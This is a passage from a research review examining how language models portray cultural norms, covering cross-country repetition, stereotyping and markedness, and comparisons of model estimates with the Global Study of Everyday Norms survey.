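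Real repeats across countries are harder to spot than these because a model often changes the local details. In *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026) tested for such repeats by hiding those details. They had five models write children's stories on 125 topics, such as honesty, for 193 nationalities, and then trained a classifier to guess the nationality from the story. On stories by GPT-4o Mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, the classifier's F1 score was 0.97, compared with 0.005 for random guessing.

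Next, they hid the words most strongly associated with each nationality, such as names, places and sports. After they had hidden 11% of the vocabulary, the classifier did no better than guessing. For the other models, the figure was between 9% and 17%. Hiding these words also made the remaining text more alike across nationalities than hiding the same number of random words did. The phrase "There lived a young boy named ..." appeared for all 193 nationalities.

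The overlap was still small in absolute terms. In GPT-4o Mini's stories on the same topic, the proportion of four-word sequences shared between stories for two different nationalities rose from 1.6% to 2.1%. But stories for the same nationality shared only 2.5%, so changing the nationality made little difference to the wording that remained. Bhatt and colleagues did not collect human-written stories, and children's stories about honesty may well resemble each other everywhere. The models were also fairly old or small. The method would still work for norms. A researcher could hide "Japan", "sake" and "izakaya" before comparing a Japanese norm about drinking with a Mexican one.

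### Repetition as a ranking signal

Nguyen and colleagues also used the repeats. They added up how often GPT-3.5 had produced the assertions in a cluster and treated the total as a sign of the cluster's importance. For example, their cluster about tipping in Japan has a frequency of 9. Five of the nine are "Not a common practice", and the other four are longer versions filed under "leaving tip", "tipping at restaurants" and "tipping service staff".

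Some evidence supports this ranking. Crowd workers gave the 60,000 most frequent statements an average plausibility of 1.59 out of 2, compared with 1.53 for the whole collection. This suggests that statements GPT-3.5 produced repeatedly were slightly more reliable than those it produced once.

The frequency, like a next-word probability, doesn't measure how many people in Japan follow or endorse the norm. Running each prompt ten times instead of five, for example, would roughly double it. The frequency also rises when the list of concepts has more names for a subject, as it does for tipping. The cluster's summary sentence mentions rudeness, but only four of the nine occurrences do, so the frequency of 9 overstates how often GPT-3.5 made the injunctive claim.

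How often a model mentions a norm may also depend on whether people find it worth writing about. Travel guides warn visitors not to tip in Japan, but they have little reason to add that diners should pay the bill, even though far more people would insist on that rule.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem outside culture in *Verbalized Sampling*. When they repeatedly asked models to name a US state, the models mostly named a few, such as California and Texas. The researchers then asked for many states at once, each with a probability. Averaged over ten trials, Claude 4 Sonnet's probabilities closely matched how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a large collection of training text. This was a much better spread of answers, but it still reflected how often text mentions each state. For norms, the equivalent would be how often people write about a custom.

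### Sameness within and between models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that using several models to avoid the habits of one may add less variety than expected. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests based on real users' prompts, and sampled 50 answers per request from each model. Among the 25 models they report in detail, the average similarity between one model's answers to a request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen, a Chinese model, wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

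Answers to unrelated requests had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2, but they are a poor baseline for these numbers, because any two answers to the same request will be more similar than that simply by sharing a subject and usually a format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs scored above about 0.7, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers decided that two ideas were different. In the original study, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. So the answers were more alike than the shared request explains, but the excess was much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggested.

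The same problem arises when researchers remove repeats from norm banks. A similarity threshold that seems strict may merge different norms about the same subject, so researchers need to know how similar such norms usually are before choosing a threshold.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that models often repeat a single idea. When they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. But people have made that comparison since antiquity, and neither study measured how often people make it today. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowd workers but did not use the answers because they suspected that most came from language models. A study that asks people to write down their country's norms online could easily have the same problem.

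Agreement between models is also weak evidence that a norm is correct. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared estimates from four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) with the Global Study of Everyday Norms (GSEN), a survey in which about 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 everyday scenarios. The models tended to be accurate on the same behaviours: for any two models, the correlation between their accuracy on the 15 behaviours was between 0.79 and 0.90. A second model is therefore likely to be a poor check on the first where the first is least accurate, though this doesn't prove that the models made identical mistakes.

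### Why different countries get the same norms

Some repeats are correct because societies share norms. People in most societies probably think that a guest should thank the host, so a model that gave this norm for only one country would be misleading. But shared norms can't explain all the similarity, since Eriksson and colleagues found that all four models made societies look more alike than the survey did.

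Some descriptions may repeat because the prompts overlap. Multi-Cultural Norm Base used one list of topics for every culture, and MANGO's prompts all drew their examples from the same ten. If a researcher asks about criticising one's boss in six countries and gets six versions of "do it in private", the similarity may come from the question as much as from the model.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that people who rate answers prefer familiar-sounding text, and that tuning a model on their preferences makes its answers more uniform. They tested the first claim on 6,874 pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had been judged equally correct. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful if an untuned model assigned a higher probability to its wording. Some of this preference may be reasonable, because familiar wording may also be clearer.

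Their model of what follows is simple. If several answers are equally good, tuning changes their probabilities to

p(tuned) ∝ p(untuned)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β.

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", α is how strongly raters favour typical text, and β is how strongly the training keeps the model close to its untuned version. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. Suppose an untuned model answers "greet elders first" half the time and gives each of five local customs 10% of the time. If γ is 2, greeting elders rises to 83% and each local custom falls to about 3%.

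This mechanism makes countries look more alike only if the most typical answer is the same for each. If the most typical answer is about chopsticks for Japan and about pasta for Italy, the mechanism will make the two countries look more different and more stereotyped.

It is also unclear how much of the sameness comes from raters' preferences. Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured the diversity of poems at successive stages of training one model. Diversity fell from 45.4% to 20.8% when the model learned from example answers, and then to 10.8% when it learned from preferences, so the larger fall came before preferences were used. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) instead cites a study in which learning from examples preserved diversity and learning from preferences reduced it. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites evidence that sameness increases at every stage of training after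 the first.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) instead attributes the repeats to how tuned models sample answers. These models can correctly describe a range of answers in a single reply, but when asked for one answer at a time, they keep giving the same one. If this explanation is right, a model might be able to list a dozen customs for a country and still give the same one almost every time it is asked for one.

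A model may also give generic answers because it has learned little about a country. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) had OLMo-7B, a small model whose training text is public, complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat ..." for 110 cultures, 300 times each for food and for clothing. Items that came up for at least half of the cultures, such as chicken or jeans, made up 4% of the different foods and 11% of the different clothes, but 79% of the food responses and 91% of the clothing responses.

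Li and colleagues then searched the training text for documents that linked an item to a particular culture. By this test, OLMo-7B had learned at least one distinctive item of clothing for only 45 of the 110 cultures. Cultures that appeared in more documents tended to have more distinctive items, with a correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. OLMo-7B had not been tuned on anyone's preferences, so such tuning cannot be the only cause of repeats across countries. Some of the generic answers are also accurate, because most people in most countries wear shirts. Food and clothing are not norms, and current models have learned from far more text than OLMo-7B.

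No single test would separate these explanations, but each makes a different prediction.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared norms | Survey people in each country about the repeated norm | They endorse it about equally everywhere |
| Overlapping prompts | Give the same prompts to people in each country | Their answers repeat across countries as much as the model's do |
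| Typical answers | Use the same prompts before and after tuning, or ask for several answers with probabilities | Correct local norms appear before tuning, or among the less likely answers |
| Thin knowledge | Do the same, and count the training documents about each country | Correct local norms are still missing, mostly for countries with few documents |

Zhang, Yu and colleagues use the term "verbalized sampling" for asking a model for several answers with their probabilities. Their prompt asks for five responses and can limit them to unlikely ones. The method needs no access to the model's workings, so researchers can use it on commercial models. In creative writing, it produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those produced by asking for one at a time.

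More diverse norms are not necessarily true. If a model offers twenty unusual customs for Chad, people who know Chad have to check which ones exist. If most do, the model had more information about Chad than its usual answers showed. If most don't, the model may have little information about Chad, or asking for unlikely answers may have led it to produce false ones. Eriksson and colleagues had a similar problem with numerical estimates. They could not determine whether the four models had too little information about each society or whether the prompts had failed to elicit the information they had.

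## Are the described norms specific to the culture, generic or stereotyped?

A model that lists "It is disgraceful to kill a child" as an Iranian norm is correct, but the norm is *generic* because it holds in most societies, including Peru. A *culture-specific* norm describes one society and not most others, but it may also be a *stereotype*, an oversimplified picture of a group. For example, the idea that people in China see nothing wrong with working all the time is specific, but it leaves out everyone there who objects to long hours.

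Asking people only whether a norm is correct doesn't show whether it is specific to the culture, generic or stereotyped. In their study of film plots, Liu, Samir and colleagues therefore also asked how specific and stereotypical the norms were.

### Norms from film plots

The study used medium-length film plots from English Wikipedia, 20 each from China, India, Iran and the United States. Three people from the film's country read each plot and wrote three to five rules of thumb that it brought to mind and they thought their culture would accept. GPT-4o, which the paper calls GPT-4, wrote five norms per plot from a prompt that named no country. It wrote five more with cultural prompting, which added "As someone with a Chinese cultural background", or the equivalent for the other countries, to the prompt.

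A separate group of 56 people from the four cultures then rated the norms, with about five people rating each one. They rated accuracy from 1 to 5, and specificity from 1 (common to many cultures) to 5 (exclusive to this one). They also said whether the norm reinforced a stereotype about the country (yes or no).

GPT-4o's norms averaged at least 3.8 for accuracy in every country. They matched the human-written norms for India and Iran, and scored 0.1 higher for the United States and 0.2 lower for China. The human-written norms were more specific, but only by about 0.17 points, which is barely statistically significant (p = 0.037). Average specificity was between 1.7 and 2.8 whoever wrote the norms, so people wrote many generic norms too.

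Cultural prompting made no significant difference to accuracy or specificity. Liu and colleagues suggest that the plots already indicated the country, which seems likely when the characters have names such as Rajesh. The result therefore shows only that naming the country adds little when the text already contains many clues to it.

The study covers only four countries and one model that newer ones have since replaced. Western editors may have written many of the plots, and films tend to show unusual events. All the raters lived in the United States or Canada. To offset this, the researchers first showed each rater five pictures linked to their culture, such as a flag or a festival, and asked questions about them. Psychologists use this technique, called cultural priming, to bring one of a bicultural person's backgrounds to mind. But priming doesn't add knowledge, so an Iranian in Los Angeles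 may still not know how norms in Tehran have changed since she left.

### How generic norms earn high accuracy scores

The accuracy question covers only whether a norm holds in the country, so a norm that holds everywhere can score as high as one specific to that country. A model with no information about Iran could get top scores by listing things that nearly all societies condemn. Liu and colleagues think this partly explains GPT-4o's high scores.

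Specific norms are easier to get wrong than generic ones. Suppose that raters give 5 to a correct norm and 1 to an incorrect one. A model that writes only generic norms will average 5. A model that attempts specific norms and gets seven out of ten right will average 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8, although readers would learn far more about the country from its list. A model can get a specific norm wrong by borrowing it from another culture. Li, Goel and colleagues found that OLMo-7B sometimes attributed food or clothing to one culture that it had learned from texts about another.

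Specificity scores would correct for this if raters could judge specificity reliably, but that requires knowing what people in other societies think. Raters who live in North America will probably compare their culture with North America, so a norm common across Asia might look specific to China. The five ratings for "It is important to study hard" as a Chinese norm were 1, 1, 3, 3 and 5, so the raters may not have had the same comparison in mind.

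### Why specific norms tend to look like stereotypes

The raters called human-written norms stereotypes more often than GPT-4o's, by about 0.11 on a scale from 0 (no raters) to 1 (all raters). Liu and colleagues offer three explanations. People may be less careful about stereotyping their own group, since others tolerate it more from insiders. GPT-4o may lack the knowledge of these cultures needed to reproduce stereotypes about them, or it may have been tuned to avoid such stereotypes.

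The ratings give some support to the second explanation. Specificity and stereotyping had a correlation of 0.46 across all the norms, so each accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other. GPT-4o's norms were less specific, so we would expect them to be somewhat less stereotypical even if the model was not avoiding stereotypes. Comparing equally specific human-written and generated norms would show whether any gap remained.

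The paper also lists some of the norms that raters considered most stereotypical. Averaging the individual ratings for four of them gives the following:

| Norm | Country | Accuracy | Specificity | Raters who called it a stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is important to study hard | China | 5.0 | 2.6 | 5 of 5 |
| It is traditional to get an arranged marriage | India | 5.0 | 3.2 | 5 of 5 |
| It is mandatory to offer guests tea or coffee | India | 4.4 | 2.6 | 5 of 5 |
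| It is terrible to kill cows for human consumption | India | 3.8 | 4.5 | 4 of 4 |

All five raters gave the norm about arranged marriage full marks for accuracy and also called it a stereotype, so they did not think a stereotype had to be false. They may have used the word for a norm that outsiders already associate with the country, or for one that is true of many people but not everyone. A model that avoided all such norms would leave out things that Indians themselves consider true of India, but one that included them all would describe India mainly through stereotypes such as arranged marriage and sacred cows.

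Scoring a model on how well it avoids stereotypes can therefore reward it for leaving culture out. Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues (2026), in *CCBENCH*, tested whether models' answers to health questions suited 60 invented people from six cultures, each of whom followed some of their culture's health norms and avoided others. In one condition, GPT-5.2 saw only the question, with no information about the person. It still scored 47.3% on the norms that people avoided, compared with 3.5% on those they followed. The paper calls the first score "stereotype resistance", but a model can earn it by never mentioning culture.

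### When the model predicts people's ratings

GPT-4o looked much less careful when Liu and colleagues reversed the task. They took the quarter of norms in each cultural group that raters had found most stereotypical and manually added a few that contradict a stereotype, such as "It is bad to work all of the time" for China. They prompted GPT-4o to predict, from 1 to 5, how people from each country would rate the accuracy of each of the resulting 338 norms, and collected 30 answers per norm and country.

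The Chinese raters agreed moderately with the statement "It is bad to work all of the time", but GPT-4o most often predicted that Chinese people would disagree. When the prompt named no country, GPT-4o predicted strong agreement. Its predictions for the other three countries varied but leaned less towards disagreement. Liu and colleagues think this reflects the stereotype that Chinese culture endorses overwork. They point out that many young people in China now reject the "996" schedule of working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week.

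They give three other examples:

- **Living alone:** GPT-4o predicted that most Iranians would strongly agree that society does not encourage young bachelors to live alone, but the Iranian raters were divided.
- **Marrying within one's religion:** It predicted that Indians would strongly agree that this is commendable, and they did.
- **Lying for personal benefit:** Its most frequent prediction for Chinese people was a neutral rating of the norm that this is unethical. It predicted stronger disapproval for the other countries.

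Liu and colleagues conclude that tuning hid GPT-4o's biases without removing them. In their view, the model learns stereotypes from its training text, and tuning then teaches it not to write them down. But this tuning deals mostly with written answers, so the stereotypes reappear when the model has to choose a number.

### Were the stereotypes really hidden?

The evidence that the model's predictions are stereotyped is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The paper discusses four of the 338 norms and reports no overall test of whether the predictions were more stereotypical than people's ratings. One of the four predictions was correct. If raters consider a norm both accurate and stereotypical, a prediction that they will agree with it is not a mistake. The most striking example, about work, was one of the few norms the researchers added by hand.

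The prompt's wording also makes the ratings hard to interpret, because "social norms and practices" in a country covers both what people approve of and what they do. A low rating for "It is bad to work all of the time" could therefore mean that people in China work very long hours, whether or not they think it right. The human raters answered a similar question, so GPT-4o still predicted their ratings incorrectly. But its prediction doesn't show that it represents Chinese people as approving of overwork.

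The Iranian example may reflect how models answer for countries in general more than what they associate with Iran. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that models answering for a country gave far more concentrated answers than people in surveys. So thirty answers from GPT-4o will tend to agree with each other even where Iranians don't. This concentration can't explain the example about work, where the model's most common answer was also wrong.

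Concentrated answers can also make countries look further apart. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, speak of *caricature* when a model's answers differ more between countries than people's do, and of *flattening* when they differ less. For each survey question, they measured how far each country's distribution of answers was from the average distribution across countries. Their measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. They averaged it over questions and countries and calculated

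preservation = divergence in the model's answers / divergence in people's answers.

One study tested four open models on questions about values and personality. When the prompt specified only the country where the respondent was born and lived, preservation was between 184% and 501%, which is caricature. With detailed invented profiles, it fell to between 14% and 59%, which is flattening. The profiles' traits did not depend on the country, which may explain part of the flattening.

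A model can produce caricature by this measure without being wrong about any country. Suppose that 60% of people agree with a statement in one country and 40% in another. If a model always gives the majority's answer, all its answers for the first country will agree with the statement and none for the second will. The model is right about both majorities, but the divergence is about 43 times as large as in the human answers. This may be why models can exaggerate differences on this measure, while Eriksson and colleagues found that four newer models underestimated them when predicting a society's average rating.

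Liu and colleagues argue more convincingly that one kind of task can't show that a model is free of stereotypes. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), which compares stereotyping across seven kinds of task, cites research in which tuning suppressed open stereotyping but left the underlying associations intact. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) found the reverse for gender roles, with the written answers looking worse. They asked 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks.

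When asked these questions directly, five general-purpose models gave answers that had an average correlation of 0.81 with the survey. When eight models wrote scripts and other media about someone doing each task, the results shifted towards men by 0.72 points on a scale from −2 (male) to 2 (female). The shift was clear in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba but much smaller, and not significant, when the prompts about the three countries outside the United States were in English. These models looked less stereotypical when they answered questions than when they wrote, whereas GPT-4o had looked less stereotypical when it wrote norms than when it predicted ratings.

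The bias may also not be fixed. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that some models showed less bias in word-association tests when they reasoned before answering. The film-plot prompt allowed only a single number as output, so GPT-4o could not reason in writing before answering.

It is also unclear how well models know which stereotypes belong to which country. Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural (In)Competence*, gave models 728 statements, each a stereotype somewhere, and asked whether people in the United States, the Netherlands or China would recognise them. The models said yes far too often. With English prompts about the United States, GPT-5.2 correctly rejected only 13% of the stereotypes that Americans don't recognise. When the researchers examined mistakes that models had made in English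 but not in Dutch, they often found generic reasoning that ignored the country.

Spliethöver and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models react to any offensive statement the same way, but their test of this gave mixed results. Without their developers' tuning, two models did better on the United States in English but worse on the Netherlands and China in the local languages.

GPT-4o may similarly have had more a rough picture of non-Western societies than a detailed one of Iran. On the norm about young bachelors, its predictions for China and India were similar to those for Iran, and only the American prediction was the opposite. A better test would use all 338 norms and equally specific norms that nobody considers stereotypical. If GPT-4o exaggerated agreement with both kinds, the problem would be with its country predictions in general. If it exaggerated agreement only with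 the stereotypical ones, the case for hidden stereotypes would be much stronger.

### Which cultures get a label

A model can also treat a culture as exotic through its wording, even if every fact is right. Li, Jiang and colleagues (*CULTURE-GEN*, 2024) had GPT-4 and two smaller models complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Algerian. For dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat ...". They collected 100 completions per model for each combination of 110 countries and regions and eight topics, including food, music and clothing.

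Some completions contained only the name of a dish, such as couscous and Merguez sausages. Others contained "traditional Algerian cuisine" or an explanation in brackets, as in "harira (a rich lentil soup)". The researchers treated the word "traditional", the culture's name and the brackets as signs of *markedness*. Linguists use this term when one category is treated as the default and others need a label, as with "nurse" and "male nurse".

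Nearly all of GPT-4's completions about clothing in African-Islamic countries and much of Asia contained the word "traditional" or the culture's name. Mistral-7B used these markers least often for English-speaking, Latin American and Nordic countries. Li, Jiang and colleagues call this pattern "othering" because it treats some cultures as normal and modern and others as foreign and traditional.

A more innocent explanation for the brackets is that every prompt was in English, and many English speakers don't know what harira is. The charge of othering would be stronger if a model also explained harira when writing in Arabic, or left American dishes unexplained there. "Traditional Algerian cuisine" is harder to defend, since it gives the reader almost no information. A model may write it when it can't name a specific dish, which would make the phrase a sign of thin knowledge as well as of othering.

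MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Authenticity*, also argue that models describe cultures as an outsider would. They compared descriptions of cultures by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku with what people in nine countries considered most important about their own culture. The people emphasised a few things, while the models covered food, art, religion, customs and other topics fairly evenly. They liken the models' approach to a "tourist gaze". The three models' errors were also similar, with correlations of about 0.97.

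Part of this may come from the method. A long reply counted as mentioning a subject if it touched on it at all, so thorough replies were bound to look as if they covered every subject evenly. If three models all cover everything evenly, their errors will also match, because the same human answers are subtracted from nearly the same numbers. The comparison still shows a limit of rating norms one by one, since every norm in a list can be accurate and specific while the list misses what people in that culture care about most.

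A newer study of markedness looks at image generators that use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt before drawing. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) gave three such systems 280 everyday scenes, such as "a living room". They submitted each scene in English with no country named, and then in a local language with a country named, for 31 combinations of country and language. Their markedness score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two rewritten prompts.

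The United States had the lowest scores, from 0.21 to 0.31 depending on the system, and Finland had the highest, up to 0.47. Some of this gap may come from language, because the prompts about the United States were in English, as were the prompts that named no country. A high score isn't necessarily bad, since living rooms in different countries should look different.

Urman and colleagues therefore measured flattening separately. They use the term differently from Chae and colleagues, to mean the use of a few stock words for a country whatever the scene. Their score averages the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive of the country and the share of scenes that received at least one of the country's ten most distinctive words.

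Swiss and Nordic settings scored highest for flattening, or how narrowly a model describes a country, so models can stereotype rich Western countries too. The descriptions used words such as "snow", "alpine" and "chalet", and each setting's ten most distinctive words covered 77% to 96% of its scenes, including scenes about politics and advertising. Scenes set in Egypt featured pyramids and sphinxes. Some Arabic-speaking settings had high markedness but only moderate flattening, so a country that a model treats as foreign is not always the one it describes most narrowly.

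The rewriting caused many of these stereotypes. The researchers gave the original and rewritten prompts to two image models that don't rewrite prompts themselves. Kangaroos became distinctive of Australia, and pubs of Britain, only when the prompts had been rewritten. India was a partial exception, because the image models added some markers of their own. This experiment covered only four English-speaking settings.

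A text can also be both generic and stereotyped. In the children's stories for 193 nationalities, Bhatt and colleagues found that the words that set each nationality apart, such as names and places, were offensive on average for 19 countries, mostly in the Global South, while the plots were largely interchangeable. Norms can combine the two in the same way. "Bring a gift when you visit" is generic, but the choice of gift can be stereotyped.

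## How closely do a model's reports match what people in each society say?

The study of film plots covered only four countries. To check a model's reports more widely, researchers need one list of behaviours that many people in many societies have rated on the same scale. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) provides such a list and its ratings from the Global Study of Everyday Norms (GSEN), the survey mentioned earlier.

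### The survey

GSEN covers 150 scenarios, each pairing one of 15 behaviours with one of ten situations, such as talking in a park or kissing in a job interview. The behaviours are arguing, bargaining, crying, cursing, eating, flirting, kissing, laughing out loud, listening to music on headphones, reading a newspaper, resting, shouting in anger, singing, talking and using a mobile phone. The situations are a funeral, a library, a workplace, a job interview, a restaurant, a public park, a city pavement, a bus, a cinema and a party.

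Between July 2023 and May 2024, 25,422 people in 90 societies took the survey in a local language. Each person rated a random selection of scenarios on a six-step scale from "extremely inappropriate" (−2.5) to "extremely appropriate" (+2.5). Each scenario's average rating in a society serves as the measure of the norm there, and a typical average is based on 54 ratings. Of the 13,500 possible averages, 32 are missing, mostly because the survey left out kissing in Kuwait and Saudi Arabia and flirting in Kuwait.

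The ratings concern approval, so they measure injunctive norms. As with questions about what people "should" do, respondents could answer for themselves or for their community.

People's answers varied much more between scenarios than between societies. People nearly everywhere ranked the scenarios similarly, and Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues describe the variation between societies as relatively small. A model can therefore get most of a society's norms roughly right without any information about that society.

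### Two ways to get the differences wrong

To see whether models also capture the differences, Eriksson and colleagues prompted GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the survey averages. Each prompt told the model to imagine that a number of people from a named society had rated a scenario. The model then had to estimate their average rating to two decimals and write nothing else. Each model did this five times for every average in the survey, for a total of 67,340 answers per model.

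The researchers measured two kinds of error. For a single scenario, let *h* stand for the survey averages in the different societies and *m* for the model's estimates. Compression compares how widely the two sets of numbers spread:

compression = SD(*m*) / SD(*h*).

SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how far numbers typically lie from their average. A compression below 1 means that the model makes societies look too similar. The cross-cultural correlation measures whether the model gives higher estimates to the societies that are more accepting:

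*r* = Σ(*m* − mean of *m*)(*h* − mean of *h*) / √[Σ(*m* − mean of *m*)² × Σ(*h* − mean of *h*)²],

where Σ means adding up over all societies. It is 1 if the estimates rise exactly in step with the survey averages, and 0 if they have no linear relation to them. The researchers calculated both numbers for each scenario and then averaged over the 150 scenarios.

An invented example with five societies shows why both are necessary.

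| | P | Q | R | S | T | Compression | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | | |
| Model A | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Model B | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |

Both models' estimates differ between societies by half as much as the survey results do. Doubling Model A's estimates would reproduce the survey exactly. The same correction would give Model B's estimates the right spread, but they would still wrongly show the behaviour as more acceptable in P than in T.

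### What the four models got right and wrong

All four models had both problems. The table also gives the within-society correlation, which measures how closely a model's estimates for one society follow the survey results across scenarios.

| Model | Compression | Cross-cultural correlation | Within-society correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
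| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The result for compression has the strongest support. Eriksson and colleagues noticed it in GPT-5's answers and preregistered it in April 2026, recording the prediction and the rule for judging it before they prompted the other three models. The rule required the whole 95% confidence interval to lie below 1. The highest upper limit among the three models was 0.55, so the prediction held easily. A software fault had hidden most of GPT-5's answers when the researchers wrote the prediction. Correcting the fault lowered GPT-5's compression figure from 0.58 to 0.49 but did not affect the test, which used only the other models.

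The cross-cultural correlations are low. Depending on the model, 49% to 66% of the scenarios had a correlation below 0.3. At a correlation of 0.3, a model's estimates account for about 9% of the variation between societies (0.3² = 0.09). These correlations are exploratory, since no one had predicted a value for them.

Part of the shortfall comes from the survey, because an average of 54 ratings is only approximate. Eriksson and colleagues compared two halves of the respondents in each society and calculated that even a perfect estimate of the true averages would correlate with the survey at only about 0.90. Correcting for this and for variation in the models' repeated answers raised the correlations to between 0.26 and 0.40. Correcting for noise in the survey raised compression to between 0.47 and 0.54.

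Within a society, the models spread their ratings across scenarios 1.33 to 1.58 times as widely as people did. They exaggerated the difference between talking in a park and cursing at a funeral, for example. Avoiding extreme numbers therefore doesn't explain why they understated the difference between Sweden and Ethiopia.

A low compression figure is also not always a fault. Someone who knows little about how societies differ should keep their estimates close together, because bold guesses in the wrong direction produce large errors. If a model gets the overall average right and its estimates correlate with the survey at *r*, its squared error is smallest when its compression also equals *r*. With a correlation of 0.3, estimates with a compression of 0.47 are therefore already too spread out, and stretching them to the survey's full spread would increase the squared error by about half. The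 weak correlation is the more serious problem. A developer could easily widen the estimates, but that would help only if the model first became better at identifying which societies are more accepting.

The models were also poor at estimating how norms had changed. GSEN shares 120 scenarios and 26 societies with a survey from 2000 to 2003, so the researchers had the models estimate ratings for the present and for twenty years earlier. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the direction of change right 65% of the time, and the other models between 46% and 52%. Always answering "more acceptable" would have been right 56% of the time. Some of Gemini's correct answers were about headphones, which nearly every society now accepts more than it did in the earlier survey. Without those scenarios, Gemini was right 62% of the time, compared with 51% for always answering "more acceptable".

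### Why kissing is easier than talking

The correlation varied widely around its average, depending on the behaviour. For GPT-5, it was 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for cursing, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. GPT-5 could therefore predict fairly well where people object to kissing in public, but could barely predict where they object to talking.

GSEN offers a possible reason. It asked some respondents what someone who disapproved of a behaviour would consider the main problem with it. The options included that it was vulgar, that it was inconsiderate and that it lacked sense. GPT-5 was better at telling societies apart on behaviours for which people chose "vulgar" more often out of these three. This was Eriksson and colleagues' other preregistered prediction, and it held for all three later models. The correlation between vulgarity and accuracy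 was between 0.48 and 0.54 after adjustment for how much societies differed on each scenario.

They suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in what is vulgar, so models have more text to learn from. That fits the earlier point that travel guides discuss tipping but not paying the bill. People rarely have a reason to write about cultural differences in reading a newspaper on a bus.

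Models might also rank societies well on acceptance of kissing without having learned anything specific about it. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues found that societies where people care more about harm and liberty than about loyalty, authority and purity are more accepting of vulgar behaviour. These societies also tend to be less religious, so a model that had learned only how religious each society is could rank them fairly well on kissing. The same ranking would work less well for behaviour that people consider inconsiderate, because societies that care more about harm and liberty judge it relatively harshly. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing the models with a formula that uses only a society's religiosity. If the formula did as well on kissing as GPT-5, the correlation of 0.62 would be weak evidence that GPT-5 knows anything specific about kissing.

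The evidence about vulgarity also rests on few behaviours. Kissing, flirting and cursing had vulgarity scores of 0.46 or more, and no other behaviour scored above about 0.20. When the researchers removed one behaviour at a time from GPT-5's results, the association held, but each test still included at least two of the three vulgar behaviours. Models may do well on sex and swearing but not on vulgarity in general. GSEN has too few behaviours to tell, so Eriksson and colleagues call their interpretation provisional.

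### Are models more accurate about richer societies?

The models appeared more accurate about more developed societies. Eriksson and colleagues corrected for each model's general tendency to rate everything too low or too high, then compared its average error within each society with the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy. Errors fell as development rose, with correlations from −0.52 to −0.77.

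Most of this gradient disappeared when the researchers accounted for how much a society's norms differ from the average of the other societies and for dispersion, which is how widely the society's own averages vary across the 150 scenarios. In a combined analysis, development had a small effect for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and no clear effect for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

Dispersion had the largest effect in all four models, which makes sense because the models exaggerate the differences between scenarios. If people in a society rate most scenarios near the middle of the scale, a model that gives very high and very low ratings will make large errors there. Less developed societies tend to have lower dispersion, so a model's errors about them may come from giving strong ratings everywhere rather than from a lack of information about those societies. But development and dispersion are so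 closely correlated (0.71) that the analysis can't cleanly separate their effects.

Where dispersion is low, people may see less difference between a funeral and a party, or some respondents may have clicked through the survey without reading it. Random answers pull every average towards the middle. Only 15,599 of the 25,422 participants passed GSEN's attention check, and the pass rate differed greatly between societies. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues repeated their own analysis with only those who passed and got similar results. The comparison with the models used everyone, and none of its many robustness checks was limited to those who passed.

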